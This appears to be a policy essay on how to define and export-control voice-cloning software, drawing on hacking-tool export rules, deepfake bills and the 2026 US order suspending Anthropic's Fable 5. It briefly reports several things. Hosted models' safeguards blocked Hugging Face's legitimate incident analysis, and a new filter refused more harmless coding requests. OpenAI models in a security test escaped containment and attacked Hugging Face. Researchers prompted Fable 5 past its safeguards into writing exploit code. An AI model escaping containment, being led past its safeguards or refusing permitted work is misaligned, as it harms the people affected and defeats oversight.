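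### Whether the text describes ordinary programming

Sergey Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, criticised the text on technical grounds in his comment to BIS, and he and Anna Shubina added notes on the agency's answers. In their view, the entries describe how programmers work in general. Software engineers make progress by automating tasks and writing programs that generate other programs, and security specialists do the same with exploits. A control on software that generates or communicates with intrusion software is therefore a control on automation. Bratus thought this would help attackers, because defenders have to protect whole organisations and can't do that by hand.

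He gave several examples of defensive tools that the text covers:

- **Malware sandboxes** run a captured virus in a sealed environment and exchange messages with it to learn what it does. Most antivirus engines contain one.
- **Rescue tools** attack the attacker's program. Cisco had released one that used a flaw in the TeslaCrypt ransomware to extract the key and recover the victim's files.
- **Automatic exploit generators** search a program for flaws and prove each one by producing a working exploit. Software makers value the proof, because it shows that their existing defences don't already block the attack.
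- **Training exercises** use deliberately faulty software, and the students' answers are exploits.

The defense of the entries survives mostly in BIS's own answers, which Bratus and Shubina quote. BIS said that the list does not control exploits or malware, and that the definition excludes malware that only damages or destroys systems. It said that the control on know-how covers only the part "peculiarly responsible" for making intrusion software work, and that nothing already public is controlled. BIS also said that, apart from penetration-testing products, it knew of no defensive products the rule would catch, and it invited people to name any.

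This reply is partly right. The words "specially designed" exclude email programs, compilers and other general software that an attacker happens to use. Bratus listed Nmap, which maps the machines on a network, alongside Metasploit, but Nmap looks like a weak example for the same reason, since its main purpose is to find machines, not to deliver exploits. The point about destructive malware is less convincing, because a program that wipes a disk clearly modifies data, which is one of the two functions.

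Bratus is right about sandboxes and exploit generators, though. Their makers build them specifically to operate or generate intrusion software, so the words "specially designed" don't exempt them. That wording depends on the kind of software a tool handles, and virus analysts and spyware operators handle the same kind.

BIS's distinction between a flaw and its exploitation has a similar weakness. Software makers give low priority to flaws that existing defences already block. To get a flaw fixed, a researcher has to show that an exploit works reliably despite those defences, which is the information BIS meant to control. Bratus also noticed that BIS left information on the causes of a flaw uncontrolled, but would by default refuse a licence for anything with a zero-day capability. When nobody else knows about a flaw, an explanation of its cause is most of what a skilled person needs to exploit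 it. BIS took "zero-day" and "rootkit" (software that hides an intruder's presence) from professional slang without defining them.

British officials read the same international wording narrowly, which shows that a sensible regulator could work with it. But a researcher abroad, or a developer without a lawyer, can rely only on the printed text. Ruohonen and Kimppa put much of the blame on the process. The states agreed the entries without extensive public discussion, and officials consulted too few people who knew the technology, as they had when governments tried to control encryption in the 1990s. For a voice-cloning rule, avoiding this mistake would mean showing a draft to speech engineers and asking them to list everything it covers.

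### Defining a hacking tool by the owner's consent

Some critics proposed defining hacking tools by lack of consent. Such a definition might cover software designed to run on a device, or take data from it, without the permission of its owner or administrator.

Defining the tool by the lack of the owner's permission works well on most of the difficult items above. A company that installs a security agent on its own laptops has given permission, and so has a user who accepts automatic updates. Permission also covers a researcher who runs a proof of concept on a lab machine and a virus analyst who runs a sandbox on their own computer. Spyware stays inside the definition even when the police use it under a warrant, because a judge's permission is not the owner's. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the rule. The human-rights groups behind the 2013 entries wanted a control because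 officials were using spyware.

Penetration testing is the exception. The software works equally well whether or not the bank has agreed to the test, so a definition based on design gives no clear answer. Because consent depends on the particular use, a rule can regulate the user's conduct, as laws against computer intrusion already do, or restrict sales based on what the seller knows about the buyer. US export law eventually took the second approach, without changing the definition of intrusion software. BIS's 2021 licence exception is unavailable to an exporter who knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the item on a system without the authorisation of its owner, operator or administrator.

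Consent seems an even more natural criterion for voice cloning, because the wrong is using a person's voice without asking. A drafter could define the restricted tool as one that clones a voice without first checking that the speaker agrees. This requirement is workable for a hosted service, though the Consumer Reports tests showed how weak the checks have been. It would amount to a ban on open-weight cloning models, which could not reliably meet it because users run them on their own machines and can delete any check the developer included.

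The check also blocks some of the people with the best reasons to clone a voice. Someone who has already lost their speech can't read a consent statement aloud. Only old recordings of their voice may remain, and a relative may have to upload them. The software can't distinguish this from a fraudster uploading a stranger's videos.

### Why a speech model clones by design

The 2013 definition could at least use evasion to narrow what it covered, because most software never defeats a sandbox. A definition of voice-cloning models can't use a similar test, because the models do nothing unusual to a computer. The only defence they defeat is a listener's ability to recognise a fake voice, and they also have to sound convincing when they narrate an audiobook.

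Any speech model that takes a reference recording is designed to clone voices. In models like S2 Pro, which speak by continuing the reference clip, cloning is also hard to separate from speaking. A system can clone voices even if its developer does not offer it for that purpose. During tests in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general model that listens and talks, on rare occasions imitated the tester's voice without being asked.

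A developer can remove voice cloning from a model, as NVIDIA did with Magpie-Multilingual, or ship only fixed voices, as Kokoro's developer does. A drafter can therefore distinguish models that accept a reference clip from models that don't. But somebody can add a new voice to a fixed-voice model by retraining it on an hour of that person's speech, so a definition based on capability has to specify whether it covers the model as supplied or the model after changes a hobbyist could make. If it includes such changes, it may cover nearly every open speech model.

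Copying the two-layer design would make matters worse. The cloned recording would take the place of the exploit, the model would be the tool that generates it, and the know-how would be whatever people need to build the model. Exploit generators are specialist products, but models that accept a voice clip are now standard speech software. Their parts also have other uses. The component that turns a voice into a speaker embedding often comes from research on speaker recognition, which banks use to check that a caller is the account holder. A control on components or know-how for cloning could therefore cover the technology that detects impostors.

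Control lists often use a number, such as the speed of a chip, instead of words like "designed". A drafter could do the same for voices by restricting models that produce a convincing match, as scored by a specified speaker-recognition program, from less than a given length of recording. Developers would then know whether their models were covered, which they could not tell from the 2013 text. But the length would be hard to set. Several open models already work from three to ten seconds of speech, so a threshold that excluded them would do little, and one that included them would cover models with hundreds of thousands of ordinary users. Requiring a higher score wouldn't separate good uses from bad ones either. A patient needs a close match even more than a fraudster does, because the patient's family knows the voice and will hear it every day.

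### Three texts that already define the tool

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, passed in 2024, gives people a right in their own voice. It applies both to people who misuse a voice and to anyone who distributes an algorithm, software or other tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation.

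It is unclear whether authorisation applies to each use of a product or to its main function. If it applies to each use, a court would ask only whether the product's main function is to reproduce people's voices, and every dedicated cloning model would be at risk the first time somebody misused it. If it applies to the main function, that function must be unauthorised reproduction. This reading seems closer to the wording, but hardly any product on the open market would meet the test, since every developer will point to legitimate users such as narrators and patients.

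Senators have written a narrower test into a federal bill. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would create a right over "digital replicas", which it defines as highly realistic computer-generated representations that people can readily identify as a particular individual's voice or visual likeness. It would also forbid anyone to offer the public a product or service that meets any one of these tests:

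1. It is "primarily designed" to produce replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without authorisation.
2. It has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from producing such replicas.
3. The supplier, or somebody working with the supplier's knowledge, markets it for producing them.

The tests are modelled on the 1998 US law against devices that break copy protection. The bill adds that a supplier outside the special rules for online platforms is liable only if they actually know that the product meets one of the tests, or deliberately avoid finding out. A safe harbour protects everyone else, so nobody is liable for other people's replicas merely because they distributed a tool that could make them.

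Most cases depend on the words "specifically identified". A model that can clone anybody isn't designed for a particular person, so the bill wouldn't cover Qwen3-TTS or Voxtral. It would cover a file that somebody trained on one singer's voice and posted for download without asking the singer. A kit for faking calls from grandchildren probably falls outside the tool clause, because its seller doesn't know whose grandchild the buyer will imitate. A court could decide that the phrase covers anyone the user picks, but that reading would also cover general cloning models, which the safe harbour seems intended to exclude.

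This gap makes sense given who asked for the bill. S&P Global (2026) describes the bill's backers as a coalition of Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms, and the bill treats a voice as a form of intellectual property. That approach suits an actor whose voice turns up in an advertisement, but a drafter worried about phone fraud would be borrowing a definition written for a different harm.

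The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office called the vote unanimous in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported that four members, including Ted Cruz, had raised concerns, mostly about free speech. The committee also limited liability for a replica whose resemblance to someone who isn't famous is coincidental. On 30 September Blackburn took the bill to the Senate floor and Cruz alone blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which cited Politico. One senator can block a bill only when its supporters try to pass it without a full vote, so they can still take that slower route.

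China's export controls define speech synthesis by technique. In August 2020 the government added it to the catalogue of technologies that need an export licence, and the entry lists steps such as designing and labelling a collection of recordings and building statistical models of speech. The entry applies regardless of purpose or consent. Read literally, it covers the know-how behind every speech model in the country, including those that can't clone voices. Alibaba and OpenBMB have still published the weights of their cloning models, so officials either don't apply the entry to open releases or have seen no reason to object. The catalogue has changed since 2020, so drafters should check the entry's current wording before citing it.

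### Four draft definitions and eight systems

These texts and the hacking-tool entries suggest four ways to define the restricted tool. The wording here is deliberately simple.

- **Capability:** software that can produce new speech in a particular person's voice from recordings of that person.
- **Special design:** software that somebody specially designed or modified to do this.
- **Primary purpose:** software whose primary purpose is to imitate particular people without their permission.
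- **Knowing supply:** any software that can clone a voice, if the supplier knows that the recipient will use it to deceive people by impersonation.

The table applies each draft to eight invented but realistic systems. If the rule's purpose is to reduce fraud and deception, it should cover three of them. Errors are in bold.

| System | Should the rule cover it? | Capability | Special design | Primary purpose | Knowing supply |
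|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App that rebuilds the voices of patients | No | **Yes** | **Yes** | No | No |
| Dubbing tool that keeps an actor's voice in other languages | No | **Yes** | **Yes** | No | No |
| General audio model that can imitate a voice if prompted | No | **Yes** | No | No | No |
| Laboratory tool that clones public figures, without asking them, to train detectors of fake speech | No | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | No |
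| Open-weight model that clones any voice | No | **Yes** | **Yes** | No | No |
| Packaged fraud kit with a cloning model, scam scripts and an automatic dialler | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model of one senator's voice, posted for anyone without permission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Cloning service that keeps supplying a customer it knows to be a scam ring | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
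| Wrong inclusions | | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Omissions | | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Definitions based on capability or special design miss nothing, but they also cover most of the legitimate systems. Special design, which the 2013 entries relied on, excludes only the general audio model, because companies specially design dubbing tools and patients' apps to clone voices, just as virus analysts specially design sandboxes to run viruses. A special-design rule also gives developers a reason to sell cloning as a side feature of a larger product, which would exempt the product without making it safer.

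The detector laboratory is the voice-cloning counterpart of the penetration tester. Its tool exists to imitate people who haven't agreed, so a primary-purpose test would wrongly cover it. Adding the words "in order to deceive" would exempt the tool, but would also leave unclear whether the restriction covers the model of the senator's voice, because whoever posted that model can say it was meant for satire.

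Knowing supply does best on this count. Unlike the other three, it regulates a transaction, so the same software can be lawful to give to one person and unlawful to give to another. It doesn't cover the posted model because someone who puts a file on a public website doesn't know who will download it. A rule that combined primary purpose with knowing supply would cover all three harmful systems and wrongly include only the laboratory.

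The counts depend on the choice of the eight systems and weight every error equally, which no government would do. They also hold only if officials know the facts. The seller of a fraud kit will label it as something harmless, such as a novelty greeting-card maker, so a purpose test needs evidence beyond the label, such as how buyers use the product. The NO FAKES Act's tests on commercial use and marketing provide some of that evidence. The Act's current tool clause would cover the senator's voice but not the fraud kit or the service that supplies the scam ring, which makes two omissions and no wrong inclusions.

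The open-weight model is the most important row for policy, and reasonable people will dispute its "No." If a government decides that such models do enough harm to justify a restriction, the capability definition has four wrong inclusions and the special design definition has three, still with no omissions. Primary purpose and knowing supply each gain an omission, for a total of two, because the developer of a general model neither aims at impersonation nor knows who downloads the file. Only capability and special design cover open-weight models, and they also cover the patients' app and the dubbing tool, which may run on the same weights. A drafter who chooses either definition will have to add exemptions before anyone can say with confidence what the rule covers.

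## Decide whether published files are covered

A definition based on capability would describe Qwen3-TTS exactly, but existing export law would still let Alibaba's users pass the file to anyone in the world, because software and information already open to the public are exempt from export control. This published exemption applies to almost the whole control list, so it would also apply to voice cloning if that were added. For openly released models, keeping or removing the exemption matters more than the wording of the definition.

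### What counts as published

The Wassenaar lists begin with general notes that apply to every dual-use category. One note exempts software "in the public domain", which the lists define as software available without restrictions on its further dissemination. Copyright does not count as such a restriction, so an open-source program qualifies even though its author still owns it and sets licence terms. The EU copied these notes into its own list.

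US rules have the same effect. Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations treats software and technology as published once the public can get them without restrictions on sharing them, such as from a library, an open conference or a public website. Published items are not "subject to" the regulations. That goes further than a licence exception, which applies only if the exporter meets its conditions.

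Whether an open-weight model qualifies for the exemption depends on how its developer releases it. A file on a public page under the Apache 2.0 licence clearly qualifies. A non-commercial licence, like the one on Voxtral TTS, mainly limits what people do with the file, so the model probably still counts as published, though a lawyer could argue that a ban on selling copies restricts dissemination. A developer who asks every applicant for a name and a purpose, and turns some away, has clearly restricted dissemination and probably loses the exemption.

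The developer who vets users therefore has more to fear from export law than the one who posts the file for everybody.

### The encryption dispute

The US government has removed the exemption before, for strong encryption, which it classed as a munition in the early 1990s. Phil Zimmermann's email encryption program, PGP, spread abroad over the internet in 1991, and federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in January 1996. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, which needed no export licence. A reader abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

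At the end of 1996 the government moved most encryption software from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list, but it continued to control encryption software even when it was published. It also defined posting such software on the internet as an export unless the poster took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish its source code. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him, two to one. The majority reasoned that source code is speech because programmers use it to express ideas to one another. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow. The majority also objected that officials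 had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that applicants could not get prompt review by a court.

The ruling never became binding precedent because the court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government loosened the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. That April, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the controls were lawful. People often cite these cases to show that code is speech. The cases support that claim for source code, but they leave open how far a government may regulate it.

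Under the looser rules, anyone could publish encryption source code after emailing the government its web address. Since 2021, only publishers of non-standard encryption have had to send that email.

### The gap for hacking tools

The government left the exemption in place for hacking tools, which caused a different problem. Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a popular router and writes an exploit, a small toolkit for running it, and notes on how it gets past the router's defences. The researcher could post all of it on a public website without a licence. Under the rule that BIS proposed in 2015, sending the toolkit or the notes privately to a colleague in Berlin could require a licence, though sending the exploit itself would not. Sharing the notes with a German colleague in the Boston office would also count as an export, known as a deemed export.

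Criminals can read a public website, whereas the colleague in Berlin might have helped get the flaw fixed. Responsible researchers usually tell the software maker first and publish after the fix, so the exemption helped them least in the weeks before that, when secrecy mattered most. US rules do exempt a manuscript sent to a co-author, a journal or the organisers of an open conference with the intention of publishing it, but a confidential report to a manufacturer doesn't fit that description well. The Wassenaar members eventually wrote separate exemptions for such reports.

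A voice-cloning rule would create the same gap. A company with an unreleased model might want a university abroad to test whether its detectors can recognise the model's output. Sending the university the weights would be a controlled export, but posting them publicly, where fraudsters could also download them, would not be.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025 BIS put AI model weights on the control list for the first time, in a new entry, 4E091. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the entry covered only the most advanced models, trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and excluded any model whose weights were published.

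BIS also made the control on closed models depend on what others had published. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the entry did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. If a developer published a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, a rival would no longer need a licence to send a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ abroad.

Under a separate allowance, a company could train a published model further without the new weights becoming controlled. The extra training could use up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced published model, whichever was higher. In this example 25% is 10²⁶ operations, so the company could add that much training.

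This turns the idea of marginal risk into a calculation, since controlling a closed model achieves little if people can download an equally advanced one. Its weakness is that a single release by a company in any country loosens the control for everyone.

Voice models fall far below these figures. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, the unit of text or sound that a model processes. A model with four billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would need about 2.4 × 10²² operations, roughly 4,000 times less than the threshold. So even without the exclusion for published weights, the 2025 rule would not have covered voice-cloning models. A threshold on computing power suits models that become more dangerous as they grow, but a cloning model small enough to fit on a laptop is useful to a fraudster.

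The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026). A year later, when officials became alarmed about a particular model, they had no working list entry for AI models and wrote to the company instead.

### The order of June 2026

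On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to demonstrate an exploit. The government learned of their report.

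The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that the company had refused, and that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable (quoted in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the technique narrow and said that it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later reported that every other model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese developer known for publishing its models' weights.

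Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and BIS had used the same tool on Nvidia in 2022. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
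- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the order covered all foreign nationals everywhere, including Canadian programmers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called this mismatch odd and noted that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

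Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans as well.

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter sent to Lutnick on 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies a technology as "emerging". They also asked whether open-weight models with the same capability remained in unrestricted public use. Anthropic's tests suggest that at least one did, as far as the reported exploit went. The tests don't settle whether Fable 5 with its safeguards fully removed would have been more dangerous than anything available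 for download, though Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 implies that it would.

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. His second letter dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The letter referred to "significant progress" in talks with the company, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

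The third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the requirement for both models 18 days after it began, and customers regained access the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke those promises. Spencer Fane's lawyers pointed out that the letter set no criteria for reimposing it and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

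In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the June letter, which took two models offline worldwide, had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. According to S&P Global, he said the process for these letters differs from the one for licence applications. Ordinary applications go to three other departments, but the letter required no formal approval from any of them.

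### Is using a hosted model an export?

The most important dispute for other AI companies is over the meaning of "export". Users of Fable 5 receive its answers but never its weights. Mayer Brown lists BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that the industry had relied on for the view that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein reads this as a sign that lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover remote access.

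The Harvard Law Review essay also makes a comparison with ordinary programs. Giving a foreign national in the United States a program's source code is a deemed export, but giving them the finished program is not, even though a determined engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source. The government would most likely reply that a rival can train its own model on a hosted model's answers, which is called distillation. But distillation is also a way of working backwards, so the comparison favours Anthropic's customers.

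Rozenshtein describes a better argument for the government. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that explains how to build a cyberweapon might meet that definition. This argument would support controlling such answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop them, and the two sides disputed whether they could.

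A court might have settled some of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's statutory powers. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, 2026, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so the question remains open.

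The June order concerned hosted models. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself, but the exemption removes them from that law once a developer publishes them. Commerce could try the same kind of letter on a hosted voice service such as ElevenLabs, and the company could comply within hours. But Commerce could not use the letter to recall a voice model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

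### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

By late July the administration was threatening developers of open-weight models too. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were possible responses. Exporters need a licence to send controlled goods or technology to foreign organisations on that list.

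Putting Moonshot on that list would make it harder for the company to buy American technology, but wouldn't by itself stop Americans from downloading its published models. Export controls cover what leaves a country, and these files would be entering it. The United States has a separate power, under a 2019 executive order, that was designed for imports of foreign information technology. A drafter worried about Americans downloading voice models from Alibaba or OpenBMB would need a power of that kind.

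Chinese export controls would at least apply in the right direction, to models leaving China. Uren also reported that Beijing was considering limits on the export of new open-weight models. China's export catalogue already lists speech synthesis, so officials may only need to start enforcing that entry against open releases.

Uren opposed an outright American ban, citing an incident from July. OpenAI models undergoing a security test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. The company then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and reported that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

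Laboratories that build detectors for cloned speech could face the same problem. If hosted services started to enforce consent properly, they would refuse to clone a politician's voice for a detector's training data, and the laboratory would need a model it could run itself. But Uren also thought that the current run of powerful open releases was ending, because the models are getting more dangerous and users can easily remove their safeguards.

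Others sought a policy between a ban and no rule. MacCarthy's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) argued for mandatory safety testing of all models, whatever their origin. An article in Tech Policy Press agreed with an industry campaign that a ban would be a terrible idea but rejected the conclusion that open models should be exempt from risk-reduction requirements. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommended that the government drop export controls that don't work and pay more attention to the firms that provide access to models.

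Khawam (2026), in the Lawfare article *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if applied at the right chokepoints. For the largest general models, the supply of advanced chips is an obvious chokepoint. Voice models have no equivalent, because a small company can train one and an ordinary laptop can run one. The only time a government could reliably stop an open voice model is just before its developer posts the file.

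### Testing a rule that keeps the exemption

Suppose the United States adds voice-cloning software to its control list, using the capability definition. The table shows what an American developer would have to do under each version of the rule.

| What the developer does | Exemption kept | Exemption removed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the weights for anyone to download | No licence | Licence before posting |
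| Posts the weights but approves each applicant | Licence, probably, for foreign applicants | Licence |
| Sends the weights to a detection laboratory abroad | Licence | Licence |
| Shares unreleased weights with a foreign engineer in its own office | Licence, if weights count as technology | Licence, if weights count as technology |
| Sells cloning as a hosted service to foreigners | Unsettled since June 2026 | Unsettled since June 2026 |
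| Publishes a paper and the training code | No licence | Depends on whether the rule covers know-how |

If published files are exempt, the rule applies to everyone except the developers it was meant for. A laboratory that builds detectors has to wait for a licence, and a company that hosts its model may need one to put the model on a server in Frankfurt. A company can avoid the paperwork by publishing its weights, which is what the government hoped to prevent.

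A rule that keeps the exemption for published files is still worth considering for purposes other than fraud. A government might want to stop a company from selling a custom impersonation system to a foreign secret police force, and the exemption wouldn't cover such systems because vendors don't publish them. The French-backed entry on internet monitoring has worked this way since 2013. But this kind of rule does nothing to prevent phone fraud with downloaded models.

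### Testing a rule that removes it

If the exemption is removed, a developer will need permission before posting the file. Licensing officials normally ask who the buyer is and what the buyer will do with the item. Anyone can download a public file, so nobody can say in advance what all its users will do with it. Officials would have to judge whether the public should have the model at all, and export offices have little experience with that kind of decision.

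An article in Just Security also objects that controls on open models would require developers to check their customers, which would destroy open access. It also says such controls do little about domestic misuse, such as the Biden robocall. Even without the exemption, an export rule could allow an American developer to give the weights to American citizens one by one.

Delay would hurt developers considerably. The lead among open speech models changed hands between June and late August 2026, so a full 90-day review could outlast a model's time at the top of the ranking. Many people also publish modified versions of open models. If 200 people modified one model and each needed a licence to publish their version, that release would lead to 201 applications. The 2025 rule's allowance for extra training suggests a way to exempt minor changes, but a minor change can add a stranger's voice to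 a fixed-voice model.

A letter to an individual developer would avoid most of the paperwork. Weights are subject to the regulations until they are public, so BIS could write to a company a week before its planned release, if it knew about the release in advance. The company might argue that posting the file makes it published and therefore exempt, and BIS might respond that the posting was itself an unlicensed export. The 1996 encryption rules settled that question by definition, but no equivalent rule exists for weights.

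### The free-speech objection and the reply

In the United States, any licence requirement for publishing will meet the objection Bernstein raised. An essay in Lawfare takes it further for language models, arguing that they have a claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. On that view, a restriction would face strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American free-speech law, which few restrictions survive. A supporter could make a similar case for voice models, which people use for satire, drama and audiobooks.

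Rozenshtein had already replied in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that people write source code partly to explain ideas to one another, whereas weights mostly serve as instructions for a machine. Programmers don't learn how to clone a voice by reading the four billion numbers in a model. The Bernstein ruling supports the distinction between source code and weights, since the judges relied on the fact that programmers read source code and said they were not protecting all software.

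Courts have allowed restrictions aimed at what a program does, even for source code. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order that barred a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges agreed that the code was speech, but they applied intermediate scrutiny because the ban was directed at the program's function. The case was decided under the 1998 copy-protection law, which the senators used as the model for the tool clause of the NO FAKES Act.

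The reply seems stronger to me than the objection for weights, though no court has ruled on them. It is much weaker for papers and training code, which people do read. A rule that covered only the weights would therefore be safer in court but easier to get around, because voice models are small enough for others to rebuild from a good description.

Under middle-level scrutiny, the government would still have to show that the harm is real, that the rule materially reduces it, and that the rule doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. Without official figures on fraud committed with downloaded models, the government's lawyers would struggle to show a material reduction, especially if the real effect were as small as in the worked example.

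Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also in Lawfare, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections without waiting for the courts to decide. The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in 1965, in a case about film censorship in Maryland. The censor has to decide quickly, go to court to defend a refusal and prove that the refusal is justified, and the court has to rule promptly. Existing export licensing offers little of this protection, and the June 2026 letter offered even less. Adding it would make it slower to refuse a voice-cloning licence and more expensive to run the licensing system, but the delay and expense are justified when the government can stop people from publishing.

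A drafter could also remove only part of the exemption. The mildest version is the encryption compromise of 2000, in which a developer emails the government the address of the file and publishes. Officials would learn which models exist but could not stop their publication. A stricter version would use the moving threshold from the 2025 rule and require a licence only for a model that can do something no published model can. Restricting these models has the best chance of averting harm. This version would affect few developers, and it would lapse for each capability as soon as any developer abroad published a model that had it.

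## Protect defenders and researchers

A rule that covers open voice-cloning models needs exemptions for people it is not meant to stop, such as patients and dubbing studios. The US government learned this in 2015, when it proposed an export rule on hacking tools with almost no exemptions and met near-unanimous opposition. It did not finish a rule that security researchers could work under until 2022.

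### What BIS proposed in May 2015

BIS normally writes Wassenaar changes straight into US law. This time it published a proposal and asked for comments, a step that Kevin Wolf, then the Commerce official in charge of export controls, called unprecedented (Wolf 2016, *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf*). His staff had begun to suspect that the control on know-how reached much further than they had understood when the United States agreed to it. BIS admitted in its Federal Register notice that it did not know what the impact would be.

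BIS's proposal would have required a licence for every destination except Canada and removed nearly every exception to that requirement other than the one for exports to, or on behalf of, the US government. The listed tools could not have used the exception for mass-market products, under which off-the-shelf software is normally exported. Many penetration-testing products would also have lost the separate encryption exception under which they had been exported. BIS said it expected to compensate with broad licences for certain kinds of buyers and destinations.

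An applicant had to describe what the product did, name any components from other companies and explain how the product ruled out rootkit and zero-day functions. BIS would normally refuse an application for a product with either function. It could also demand the source code of the controlled parts, which may be most of what a small vendor owns.

BIS promised to look favourably on some exports, including those to American subsidiaries outside certain countries and to "foreign commercial partners" in friendly countries. A partner needed a contract with the American company. That suits a firm with regular suppliers, but people without such contracts often find flaws. Wolf's summary of the comments describes researchers who are self-taught, have no prior relationship with any security firm and may be unknown until they report a flaw.

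### Who objected, and what they wanted instead

BIS had received 264 comments by the time of a congressional hearing on the proposal in January 2016. Wolf described virtually all of them as negative. The largest companies tried to count the licences they would need:

| Company | Estimate of new licences |
|---|---|
| Symantec | At least 1,000, against fewer than a dozen at the time |
| Microsoft | Hundreds or thousands |
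| Google | Thousands, perhaps tens of thousands |

Symantec gave its figure at the hearing transcribed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Wassenaar* (2017). Microsoft's figure comes from *Written Testimony of Cristin Flynn Goodwin* (2016), and iTnews reported Google's figure in *Google joins chorus against infosec export controls proposal*.

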